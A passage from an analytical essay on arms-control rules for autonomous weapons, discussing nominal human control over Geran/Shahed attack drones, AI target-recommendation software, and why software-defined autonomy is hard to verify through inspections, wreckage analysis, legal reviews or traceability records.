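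Bode and Watts make a better case for going further, based on loitering munitions. They argued in 2023 that states should preserve direct, real-time human assessment of each target, restrict how long and over what area such weapons operate, and keep machine learning out of their targeting functions.

Their worry that human control may become merely nominal applies to a Geran with a video link. An operator who has 75 seconds for each drone and approves whatever the software highlights is still choosing the target, so the drone stays outside the elements. An army could exploit this by keeping one hurried person in the process. A rule about the quality of human control would prevent this, for instance by limiting how many drones one operator may handle. But if the rule required real-time assessment for every one-way attack drone, it would also ban the basic Geran-2. Bode and Watts don't count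 the Shahed as a loitering munition, so their proposals don't have to include such a broad requirement.

Software that recommends targets before launch raises a similar problem. SIPRI notes that the rolling text it examined did not cover AI systems that only support a human's targeting decision. If software proposes 300 buildings and an officer approves them all in an hour, he has an average of 12 seconds for each. The Gerans sent to those buildings are as simple as the first ones Russia launched.

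### How could anyone check?

The boundary in paragraph 25 depends on software. An update may turn a Geran-5 that uses its camera only to navigate into an autonomous weapon, without adding a part or changing its exterior. Some other arms rules, by contrast, concern things that inspectors can examine. For example, another CCW protocol bans anti-personnel mines that ordinary detectors can't find, and anyone with a mine and a detector can test for that.

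A factory inspection would prove little. Inspectors could photograph the airframe, list the chips and run the installed program, but a crew could replace that program the night before an attack. Banning powerful computers wouldn't solve this either, because drones can also use that hardware to navigate.

States are also reluctant to show their code. Türkiye said that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. Inspectors could instead test how a drone behaves by showing pictures of tanks and lorries to its camera and recording whether the flight controller receives new commands. A drone that turns towards a lorry nobody selected would fail, but a lack of reaction wouldn't prove that a drone can't select targets, because its search program might start only over a certain place.

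In wartime, investigators can usually examine only downed drones. Ukrainian officials could read the Molniya's code because Russia hadn't encrypted it, but Russia could easily encrypt the code in future drones. Investigators can prove that a drone had search software by finding it, but failing to find it in several drones is much weaker evidence that others lack it.

Suppose Russia installed the software on one Geran in a hundred, or about 50 of the 5,000 it launches each month. If investigators examined 50 intact computers chosen at random, there would be a 60% chance that none contained it. They would need to examine about 300 for a 95% chance of finding at least one that did. Real wreckage isn't a random sample, and Russia might reserve the software for drones that are hard to shoot down.

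Legal reviews can't fill this gap, because each state reviews its own weapons and Article 36 doesn't oblige it to publish the results. A review applies to the version the lawyers examined, so if engineers later add search software to a drone approved for fixed coordinates, the state should review it again. Outsiders may never learn of the change.

A traceability requirement would have helped in investigating individual strikes. If drones had to keep a protected record of their software version, their orders and what triggered the final dive, an army accused of using an autonomous weapon could show that the drone had flown to stored coordinates. The record would have to reach a ground station before impact or survive the explosion, and outsiders would need a way to detect forgery. An army could also refuse to hand it over. But without such a record, even a government that wanted to disprove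 the accusation might have no evidence to offer.
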